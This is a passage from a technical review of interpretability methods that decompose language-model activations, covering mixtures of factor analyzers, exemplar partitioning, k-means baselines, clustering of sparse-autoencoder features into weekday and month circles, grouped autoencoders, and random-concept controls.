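r_k(x) = π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

The best estimate of the position within the region is

ẑ_k = (I + W_kᵀ Ψ⁻¹ W_k)⁻¹ W_kᵀ Ψ⁻¹ (x − μ_k)

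and the activation decomposes as

x ≈ Σₖ r_k(x) (μ_k + W_k ẑ_k)

Usually, one region should have nearly all the probability, and the sum is then approximately a centroid plus a local offset. The individual columns of W_k have no fixed meaning, because rotating them among themselves leaves W_k W_kᵀ unchanged. The data determine only the subspace they span.

The noise term is less flexible because Ψ is diagonal. The fit therefore depends on the coordinate system used for the activations, which is largely arbitrary in the residual stream. Retraining on rotated activations would show how much the regions change with the choice of coordinates.

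Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions for each of four layers: layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations from the Pile, starting from k-means centroids and then adjusting all parameters by gradient descent to make the data as probable as possible. Each region has one centroid and ten loadings, which for Llama are vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a mixture with 32,000 regions has about 1.4 billion parameters for a single Llama layer.

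### Two activations that differ only in norm

The activations (3, 4) and (30, 40) differ only in norm, so k-means that measures angles from the origin treats both as (0.6, 0.8) and always puts them in the same cluster. Subtracting the average activation first, as in the Qwen experiment, makes the result depend on that average. With an average of (10, 10), the centered activations have a cosine of −0.96 and would probably fall in different clusters.

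An MFA can model the pair in two ways. Suppose a region has its center halfway between them, at (16.5, 22), with one loading of (12, 16) and a noise variance of 1. The variance is then 12² + 16² + 1 = 401 along their shared direction and 1 perpendicular to it. Both activations belong to this region, and the MFA represents their difference in norm as local variation, with local coordinates of −1.12 and 1.12.

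Clustering by region may instead separate (3, 4) from (30, 40), even though they point in the same direction. If most activations lie in two tight groups, one around each point, two small regions will fit better than one long region that is mostly empty. The result depends on how the activations are distributed between the two points. Neither outcome shows that the language model uses the difference in length, but a researcher could find that difference in the decomposition and test it. This isn't possible after normalization, which removes the difference.

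The rank limits how often this works. If norms vary along the same direction in every region, as they do in subspace 9 of GPT-2, each region would need one of its ten loadings for that direction.

### Broad and narrow regions

Shafran and colleagues sampled 50 regions from each mixture, 600 in total, to find out what the regions contain. They gave GPT-5-mini 25 typical contexts for each region and had it label the region narrow if the contexts shared a specific token or pattern, or broad if they shared a theme. One narrow region in Llama contained the word "National", and one broad region covered film genres.

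In Gemma, the proportion of narrow regions grew as the number of regions increased, but in Llama, most regions were still broad even when the total reached 32,000. Shafran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations tend to cluster by token and Llama's by meaning.

GPT-5-mini also labeled each loading as semantic or syntactic, using the 12 contexts at each end of the loading. Broad regions had more semantic loadings, and narrow regions had more syntactic ones. For instance, three loadings of the "National" region separated historic registers, sports leagues and political committees. These labels deserve less confidence than the broad and narrow labels, because three human annotators agreed perfectly on whether each of 29 sampled regions was broad or narrow but agreed much less on 58 loadings, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

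Some topics cover several regions. In one mixture, for example, neighboring regions covered happiness, surprise and other emotions. For each of 670 regions, a language model judged whether each of the three nearest regions shared its theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, at least two in 36% and all three in 20%. On average, 39% of neighbors matched, but the matches were unevenly distributed. If each neighbor had matched independently with that probability, only 6% of regions would have had three matches. Some regions therefore belong to larger areas with one theme, while many others have no related neighbor. A comparison with randomly chosen regions would show how often the judge finds a shared theme by chance.

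Shafran and colleagues also compared the parts into which MFA and SAEs decompose an activation. They added up the norms of all the parts and calculated what share belonged to parts with a clear interpretation. The share was 96% for MFA and 29% for SAEs. Much of this difference may come from the measurement:

- MFA has two parts per activation, and the centroid includes whatever offset all activations share. If that offset is large, the centroid gets most of the weight, and one good label gives a score near 1.
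- The standards were different. Human annotators judged whether an MFA offset placed the activation among similar neighbors. For SAEs, a language model judged whether an existing description of each feature matched the context, so a poor description counted against the feature.

Subtracting the average activation from the centroids before computing their norms would be a simple correction for the first problem.

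### Locating a variable with MFA

The localization tests used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which measures how well a method can find and change one variable in a model. In the RAVEL tasks, the variable is the continent, country or language associated with a place. In the multiple-choice task, it is the position of the correct answer. All methods except DAS and masking learn their directions without labels. A labeled procedure, desiderata-based masking, then selects the directions to intervene on, so even the MFA and SAE scores depend on some supervision. The table gives accuracy in percent:

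| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | Masking alone | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
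| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAEs on every task and came close to DAS, the strongest supervised method, on most of RAVEL. For these tests, Shafran and colleagues didn't use the twelve large mixtures but trained new ones on the benchmark's own prompts, with 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for multiple choice. They reported the best combination of settings. The SAEs were trained on general text, so some of MFA's lead may be due to its more specialized training data.

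Two further experiments tested whether the regions or the local directions were responsible. In the first, the masking procedure could use only the centroids. Gemma's RAVEL scores stayed about the same, at 86, 64 and 59, but its multiple-choice score fell from 80 to 39. In the second, a single factor analyzer, which has loadings but only one region, matched the full MFA on RAVEL but scored only about 35 on multiple choice in both models.

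Shafran and colleagues infer from the first experiment that the RAVEL variables depend mainly on location. The second experiment casts doubt on this, because a few directions without separate locations worked equally well. The multiple-choice result looks like better evidence that both locations and directions are necessary, but the single analyzer had far fewer directions. An MFA with 100 regions of rank 25 has 2,500 loadings, while a single analyzer of the same rank has 25. PCA, which also has no regions, scored 77.9 in Gemma and did better than MFA in Llama. This suggests that the task doesn't need regions when there are enough directions.

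### Steering toward a centroid

For steering, Shafran and colleagues did use the large mixtures. They moved the activation partway toward a centroid:

x_new = (1 − α)x + αμ_k

For SAEs, they added a multiple of a feature's direction instead. The model continued the prompt "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for fluency and from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the description of the centroid or feature. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best steering strength. They tested 250 centroids or features at each layer.

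In Gemma, MFA's median score was about twice that of the SAEs. In Llama, it was about a third higher overall, but not higher at layer 8. In most settings, MFA also did better than difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation for texts without a concept from the average for texts with it. MFA did worse than ReFT-r1, a more elaborate supervised method, and worse than naming the concept in the prompt.

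MFA's gains came from the concept rating. Its text was somewhat less fluent, with average ratings of about 0.85 to 0.90 at Gemma's layer 18, compared with 1.00 for SAEs. The comparison may have favored MFA, because Shafran and colleagues generated its descriptions for this work, while those for SAE features came from a public database. A wrong description lowers the concept rating even if the intervention has a clear effect.

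The intervention method also matters. On a separate sample of 100 centroids from Gemma's layer 18, moving toward the centroid (interpolation) gave an average score of 0.24, while adding the centroid as a direction gave 0.12. This fits the view that a centroid is a location in the space, not just a direction. On 100 SAE features, adding the direction gave 0.195 and interpolation gave 0.177. Shafran and colleagues call this a sharp drop, but with standard deviations of about 0.2, the difference could easily be chance.

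### Exemplar partitioning

K-means and MFA both need the number of groups in advance. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) sets a maximum distance instead. The method goes through a stream of activations once, after centering them and scaling them to norm 1. If an activation is within this distance of an existing exemplar, it joins that exemplar's region. Otherwise it becomes a new exemplar. The method stops when a full batch, typically 16,384 activations, produces no new regions.

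The exemplars are real activations and never move. Rumbelow found that with moving averages instead of fixed exemplars, some clusters drifted toward the overall average and absorbed most of the stream. The distance threshold is a percentile of the distances between pairs of activations. At the first percentile, an activation can join a region only if it is about as close to the region's exemplar as the closest 1% of pairs are to each other.

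Rumbelow tested the regions on AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts. For each concept, labeled texts determine which region works best as a detector, and the detector then scores new texts by the highest cosine between any of their tokens and the region's exemplar or average. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. These are the results for layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B:

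| Regions | Detector uses the region's average | Detector uses the exemplar |
|---|---|---|
| 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |
| 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |

SAE features chosen the same way scored 0.911, and a probe trained on the labels scored 0.946. Building the regions took roughly a thousandth of the tokens used to train the SAE.

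The benchmark may be too easy to show much about the regions. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words a text contains, scored 0.931. With 226 regions, many of the 500 concepts must share a detector, and the score is still 0.889. The detectors also use the regions' averages as directions and don't use the boundaries between regions, so the result supports averaging similar activations more than dividing up the space.

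A test with known answers used 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give clues about a secret word without saying it. Rumbelow looked for regions with activations from the trained version but none from the original, and compared each region's average activation with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. In 17 of the 21 models, the secret word was among the four closest tokens for at least one such region.

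The order of the stream affects the regions, because whichever activation comes first becomes the exemplar. When Rumbelow repeated the procedure with five different orders and matched the regions between runs, a simple score predicted which regions would reappear:

D = log₁₀(n c²)

Here n is the number of members and c is the length of the average of their unit vectors, so c² is their average cosine similarity. The 20% of regions with the highest D had average cosines of 0.80 to 0.83 with their matches, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the 20% with the lowest D. Researchers can therefore use D to discard the least stable regions without rerunning the procedure.

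### Clustering as a baseline for sparse autoencoders

SAEs typically explain most of the variance in activations. This could be because activations are sums of a few features, as people sometimes infer, or because activations form clusters that an SAE can exploit. In a short online write-up, a researcher tested the second explanation by running k-means on two layers of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters to match the number of SAE features. Replacing each activation with the centroid of its cluster is like using an SAE that allows only one active feature, with a fixed strength.

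K-means explained 72% to 87% of the variance, similar to basic SAEs, but better SAEs often exceeded 90%. An earlier version of the write-up put clustering much closer to the best SAEs because it compared figures based on two different definitions of explained variance. The researcher concluded that the corrected result was not evidence for or against SAEs. Someone else repeated the analysis on GPT-2 with 3,072 centroids and got about 87%, compared with 95% for an SAE with 32 active features.

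The researcher also tentatively reported 70% to 85% for random data, but had not checked the code. This can't be right for data that vary equally in all directions. Choosing one of 16,000 centroids conveys about 14 bits, which by a standard bound from information theory can explain at most 1 − 2^(−28/512), or about 4%, of the variance of such data in 512 dimensions. If the figure is correct, most of the variance in the random data must have been in a few directions. The real activations would then need to be compared with random data that have the same covariance, because a few dominant directions would let k-means explain much of the variance even without clusters.

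With only 203 regions, Rumbelow explained 53% of the variance at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B when the reconstruction also kept each activation's length along its region's average. This isn't much evidence that the regions match the structure of the data, because a single direction explained an even larger share of the variance in the two Gemma 2 models that Delisle and Tan measured with the first token included.

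Shafran and colleagues compared squared reconstruction errors on 10 million activations from Wikipedia:

| Model and layer | SAE | K-means, 32,000 clusters | MFA, 32,000 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 6 | 0.592 | 1.104 | 0.800 |
| Gemma, 18 | 4.595 | 5.966 | 4.477 |
| Llama, 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Llama, 22 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

They write that SAEs had the lowest error throughout, but in their figures MFA had lower error at two of the four layers. At Llama's layer 8, even k-means had less than a quarter of the SAE's error. This is probably because the SAE reconstructed a few extreme tokens badly, and the error on one massive activation can outweigh thousands of ordinary errors. Reporting the error without those tokens would show whether this explanation is right. K-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of an MFA with the same number of regions, so the local directions clearly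 help.

### Why small features get lost

Rumbelow describes a limitation of any method that sorts whole activations by similarity. Suppose the activation at a color word contains a large feature for the color, a smaller one for the language and an even smaller one for the word's grammatical role. With a few regions, French and English words for red share a region. With more regions, each color splits by language, and later by grammatical role. Ten colors, two languages and five roles would require 100 regions, and none would represent French or a grammatical role on its own.

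The Qwen clusters for "in" fit this pattern. There may be no cluster for medical text in general, because the current word has a larger effect on the activation. A feature that is always small would get its own clusters only after every larger feature had been divided.

MFA reduces this problem because it could represent language as a local direction within the region for red words instead of splitting that region in two. But each region has its own loadings, so MFA would have to learn the direction again for blue words. Comparing the two regions' local subspaces could show whether they share the language direction. If they do, a method that looks for directions across the whole space, such as an SAE, needs to learn it only once.

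## Building subspaces by clustering sparse-autoencoder features

An SAE could learn one direction for French and reuse it for every word, but it tends to split a variable with many values, such as the day of the week, among several features. Engels and colleagues proposed recovering the variable's subspace by grouping features with similar directions.

### Why an SAE splits a variable

Engels and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle. An SAE with two features had to use both for every point. With ten features, the directions spread out around the circle and only some were active at a time, an arrangement the sparsity penalty favors.

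Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive how fast the number of features grows. Suppose a variable fills d dimensions, its activations have norm t, and the SAE can use at most k of its features at once, with k below d. To keep every error below ε, the SAE needs at least

C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

features, where C doesn't depend on ε. For a circle with one active feature at a time, the exponent is 1, so halving the error takes about twice as many features. Since feature strengths can't be negative, each feature covers only the points near its own ray, and a point at an angle φ from the ray is t sin φ away. An error of 10% allows 5.7 degrees on either side, so covering the circle takes 32 features. An error of 1% takes 315.

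A common sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature strengths, can be lower with extra features even when two would be enough. Reaching the point (1, 1) with features along the two axes gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, but a single diagonal feature gives only √2 ≈ 1.41. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this result. Their proof doesn't cover SAEs that instead limit the number of active features.

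### From a cluster to a circle

Engels and colleagues search for split variables in three steps:

1. Compute the cosine between every pair of feature directions and group the similar ones. For GPT-2 Small, they divided about 25,000 features from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering, which cuts a network of similarities where its links are weakest. For Mistral 7B, which had 65,536 features, they linked each feature to its two nearest neighbors, dropped links with a cosine below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster.
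2. Reconstruct every activation x from one cluster C alone, as r = Σ aⱼdⱼ over the features j in C. Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j and aⱼ is its strength, one entry of ReLU(E · x). Skip activations for which all these strengths are zero.
3. Apply PCA to the reconstructions and look for shapes.

The cosine in step 1 compares learned directions, not activations. Only step 2 uses the strengths, so a plot of the reconstructions still shows differences in norm.

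The reconstructions from GPT-2's weekday cluster form a circle in the second and third principal components, with the days in calendar order. The first component is an intensity that changes the circle's radius, so Engels and colleagues describe the shape as a cone. They also found circles for months and years of the 20th century. In Mistral, the circle of months includes seasons, with "winter" between December and January.

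Clear cases were rare. Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 500 clusters in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral, and found no obviously irreducible features in Mistral besides days and months. Dalili and Mahdavi examined clusters of more than three features in published SAEs for both models and counted the principal components needed to explain 80% of each cluster's variance. The median cluster had 2.18 features per component in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral. Directions at right angles to one another would have about 1.25, so the typical Mistral cluster needs only slightly fewer components than the same number of unrelated directions.

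### Testing whether a feature is irreducible

A cluster can span several dimensions without representing anything that needs them all. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts a and b in one of two ways:

- The parts are independent. Latitude and longitude may both be active for every place name, but they could be two separate features.
- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, one of which has fewer dimensions. An example is a code for dog breeds with a separate direction for each breed.

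Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so they measure the degree to which a two-dimensional feature f meets each one:

S = min over rotations of I(a; b)

M = max over v and c of P(|v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²])

S is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates over 1,000 rotations, and M is the largest share of points that fits in a thin band, with ε = 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M. When GPT-2's 1,000 clusters were ranked by S(1 − M), the circles for days, years and months came 9th, 15th and 28th.

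These measures can't distinguish a continuous circle from seven separate points. The best band contains about 22% of points spread evenly around a circle, and two of seven, or 29%, when the points are equally common and lie at the corners of a heptagon. S is also high for the seven points, because one coordinate almost determines the day and therefore the other coordinate. But the seven points are a mixture under the strict definition, because we can shift and rotate the plane so that b is zero only for Monday.

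Engels and colleagues noticed that the days of the week sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between neighbors, and looked for intermediate values. In layer 30 of Mistral, adding "very early" moved a day toward the previous one, and "very late" moved it toward the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated this kind of test in other settings and added controls. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Moving an activation along the ring barely changed the hour the model predicted, but shifting it outside the ring, using the difference between late and early times, changed the hour by one to two.

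Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affect layer 28. The effect was weakest around the seven days and stronger between them, so the days behave more like seven separate states than like points on a continuous scale. The regions where the effect was weak extend outward from the center like spokes. This agrees with an experiment in which Engels and colleagues moved Mistral's activations to many positions in the weekday plane. The model's answer to questions such as "Two days from Monday is" depended mainly on the angle of the position rather than its radius.

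The radius may also contain information. Gupta and colleagues varied the certainty of the day with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and the activations moved mainly along the spokes rather than from one day's spoke to another. In this plane, the direction would represent the day and the radius would represent how certain it is. A search by cosine similarity ignores the radius, so it would group certain and uncertain Mondays together.

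A model may also have a circle without using it to calculate. GPT-2 has one but solved only 8 of 49 weekday problems, while Mistral solved 31. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues could change the answer by moving the activation within the plane found by clustering. At layer 8, this shifted the average logit difference to −2.01, nearly as low as the −2.58 they got with a plane trained on labeled days.

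### Features that a cosine threshold misses

The values of a variable can point in very different directions. If seven days are evenly spaced around a circle centered on zero, neighbors have a cosine of 0.62 and days three apart have a cosine of −0.90. A cosine threshold of 0.5 still puts all seven in one cluster, because each day links to the next. With four evenly spaced values, even neighbors are at right angles, so the same threshold links none of them. When n values are spread as far apart as possible, every cosine is −1/(n − 1). This layout suits mutually exclusive features because a ReLU can remove negative interference completely.

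Clustering by cosine favors variables whose values share an offset, because the offset makes their directions more similar. If the days' directions also shared an offset as long as the circle's radius, the cosine would rise from 0.62 to 0.81 for neighbors and from −0.90 to 0.05 for days three apart. The intensity component of the weekday cluster could raise the cosines in this way.

In an informal online write-up, a small team used cosine similarity to cluster the SAE directions of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and labels everything else as noise. One GPT-2 cluster contained 17 features for compass directions, including "northern" and "southern". Another contained features for the days of the week and "yesterday", and its first two principal components again showed a circle. But HDBSCAN classified more than 90% of features as noise in every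 layer of Gemma, and it placed only about 35% in clusters in GPT-2's best layer.

The clusters also didn't all represent the same kind of thing. The compass features represent values of one variable, whereas another cluster contains five features for different uses of the word "side". The team chose examples it found interesting, so we can't tell from them how many of the remaining clusters are coherent.

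Another criterion is co-occurrence, which Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom explored in a 2024 post on interpretable subspaces. Engels and colleagues suggest combining it with cosine similarity by taking the higher of the cosine and the Jaccard similarity. The Jaccard similarity is the number of inputs that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one. The two criteria partly agree, since *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that features grouped by co-occurrence also lie closer together, at a coarse scale, than they would if the geometry were random.

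Clustering by co-occurrence can group features that are active together when an SAE represents one point on a circle, but it can't group features for values that never occur together, because their Jaccard similarity is zero. Looking for pairs that coincide less often than chance would require a lot of text. Two independent features that are each active on 0.1% of tokens coincide about once in a million tokens, so finding no coincidences in a smaller sample is little evidence that the features exclude each other.

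### Turning clusters into a partition

Clusters of features span subspaces that overlap, and together they may not cover the whole space. To compare them with NDM, Huang and Hahn converted them into a partition of GPT-2's 768 dimensions:

1. Cluster the features, and order the clusters either by the average cosine within each or by the number of features.
2. Take the next cluster and reconstruct the activations from its features alone. Call the result X.
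3. Remove everything that lies in the subspaces already chosen: X̂ = X − CCᵀX, where the columns of C are the directions selected so far.
4. Find the principal directions of X̂ by singular value decomposition. Keep those whose singular value exceeds a set fraction of the largest, and add them to C as a new subspace.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until C has 768 directions. If the clusters run out, the remaining directions complete the space.

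The order matters because the first cluster keeps its original directions, while each later cluster gets only the part of its directions orthogonal to the earlier subspaces. Suppose one cluster consists of the direction (1, 0) and another of (0.6, 0.8). If we start with (1, 0), the subspaces are the two axes, and an activation of norm 10 along (0.6, 0.8) has a component of norm 6 in the first subspace and 8 in the second. If we start with (0.6, 0.8), that activation stays in one subspace, but an activation of norm 10 along (1, 0) is split into components of norm 6 and 8.

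Here are the average Gini coefficients with spectral clustering and a fraction of 0.1 in step 4. The ranges in brackets give the number of subspaces per layer:

| Number of clusters | Ordered by average cosine | Ordered by size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 (7–9) | 0.49 (5–8) |
| 25 | 0.49 (10–13) | 0.50 (7–9) |
| 50 | 0.47 (15–21) | 0.48 (7–8) |
| 100 | 0.45 (24–26) | 0.56 (9–12) |

Neither order is always better, but the choice changes the score by 0.07 with 10 clusters and by 0.11 with 100. Starting with the largest clusters fills the space sooner and produces fewer subspaces. Lowering the fraction in step 4 has a similar effect, because early clusters then keep more directions. With 50 clusters in order of cosine, lowering the fraction from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the score from 0.47 to 0.33.

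Linking nearest neighbors, which had worked for Mistral, produced no usable partition. It gave a few huge clusters and many tiny ones, and no setting met Huang and Hahn's limits on the number of subspaces.

The clusters behind these scores are also much larger than the one for weekdays. Engels and colleagues' 1,000 clusters average about 25 features each, while ten clusters of a similar dictionary would average about 2,500. The score of 0.56 is therefore weak evidence about small features such as the weekday circle. A partition couldn't include many of those anyway, since 768 dimensions have room for only 384 planes at right angles. Engels and colleagues assume only near-orthogonality, which allows far more planes.

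### Learning groups during training

Two methods from 2026 build the groups into the autoencoder. Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) has K groups of r directions. For each group k, an encoder computes r numbers, and the model keeps only the s groups where these numbers have the largest norm:

pₖ = Eₖx

x ≈ Σ Dₖpₖ, summed over the s groups with the largest ‖pₖ‖

The norm of pₖ determines whether a group is active, while its direction can represent a value such as the month. Nothing penalizes an active group for using several coordinates. A further penalty, the sum of the singular values of DₖEₖ, shrinks a group's unneeded dimensions.

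For GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi used 4,096 groups of six directions with 20 groups active. They compared SASA with three kinds of SAE that had the same number of directions and 120 active features. One test concerned absorption, where a more specific feature activates in place of a general one. For example, a feature for snakes might activate on "snake" while a feature for words that begin with S stays inactive.

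| Measure | SASA | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Complete absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption, ten concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the member of a family, such as the weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

SASA lost 1.3% of the model's performance, about four times as much as the best SAE. Much of its gain on concept families comes from comparing a whole group with a single SAE feature. With groups of two directions, SASA's absorption rose to 43.4%, close to the best SAE's 46.4%. The first-letter test is fairer because it scores single coordinates for every method. On that test, the same change raised average absorption only from 11.3% to 13.9%.

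The test of family members may also favor SASA. Dalili and Mahdavi chose up to six SAE features by how well each one detects the family. A feature that responds only to Tuesday misses most weekdays, so this selection may leave it out and choose features that respond to every weekday but distinguish them poorly. Dalili and Mahdavi also normalized the activations for SASA but not for the GPT-2 baselines, which matters because massive activations in GPT-2 can distort SAEs.

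The steering results in Mistral are easier to interpret. Removing the part of the activation in the month group's subspace lowered the probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%, whereas a random control left it at 86.1%. Adding the group's direction raised the probability from 5.6% to 78.7%, whereas adding a random vector raised it only to 5.9%.

The interpretability company Goodfire developed the same idea for vision models. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, describes an autoencoder that keeps the blocks with the largest norms and doesn't apply a ReLU. On artificial data made from known curved shapes, one block recovered a shape better than an SAE did, even when the SAE could use as many of its best features as the block had dimensions.

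They then trained the method on DINOv3, a model that represents images, and on the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. In DINOv3, blocks of 16 dimensions rarely had a stable rank above 4. Stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, so it can understate the number of dimensions in use. A block with a variance of 5 in one direction and 1 in each of the other 15 has a stable rank of 20/5 = 4.

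*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) also used the blocks to detect the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. At every level of sparsity, the best three-dimensional block detected a class better than the best SAE feature, but a block again has more coordinates to work with. In computer-generated scenes with a moving sun, the norm of one block followed the true brightness at every height of the sun. Varying one property and recording the norm could also help explain GPT-2's subspaces with a shared direction.

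### Random concepts as a control

Meaningless data can form impressive shapes in high-dimensional spaces. Kiho Park and colleagues reported that language models represent categories as polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides and corners, and that there are certain right angles between concepts at different levels of a hierarchy. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, presented at ICLR 2025, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with random concepts and found the same polytopes. They also found the same right angles for random and even opposite concepts.

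They attribute the right angles to whitening, which makes almost any two vectors in a large space nearly orthogonal. The polytopes are also unsurprising, because three points that aren't on a line always form a triangle, and four that aren't in a plane form a tetrahedron. Similarly, in a space with thousands of dimensions, dozens of unrelated concepts will almost always form a polytope.

This criticism applies less to the weekday circle because the order of the days is additional evidence. Seven points placed at random around a circle fall in calendar order, in either direction, once in 360 times. Twelve points, one for each month, would do so about once in 20 million times. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the order, but the order could still come from word statistics without the model using it in calculations.

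The other results vary in how well they rule out chance. Gupta and colleagues used unrelated phrases and random directions as controls. Dalili and Mahdavi used random vectors as a control for steering, but not for the shapes they show inside groups. Engels and colleagues ranked the circles against all other clusters but didn't analyze random groups of features. The HDBSCAN write-up has no random comparison, and Goodfire's main comparison is with SAEs.

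Huang and Hahn included a random rotation as a baseline, which scored 0.21. The SAE partition is therefore better than an arbitrary one, but the clustering may not be the reason, because the directions in step 4 come from real activations whatever the clusters are. Running the same conversion on randomly assigned features, with the original cluster sizes, would separate the effect of the clustering from the effect of using real activations.
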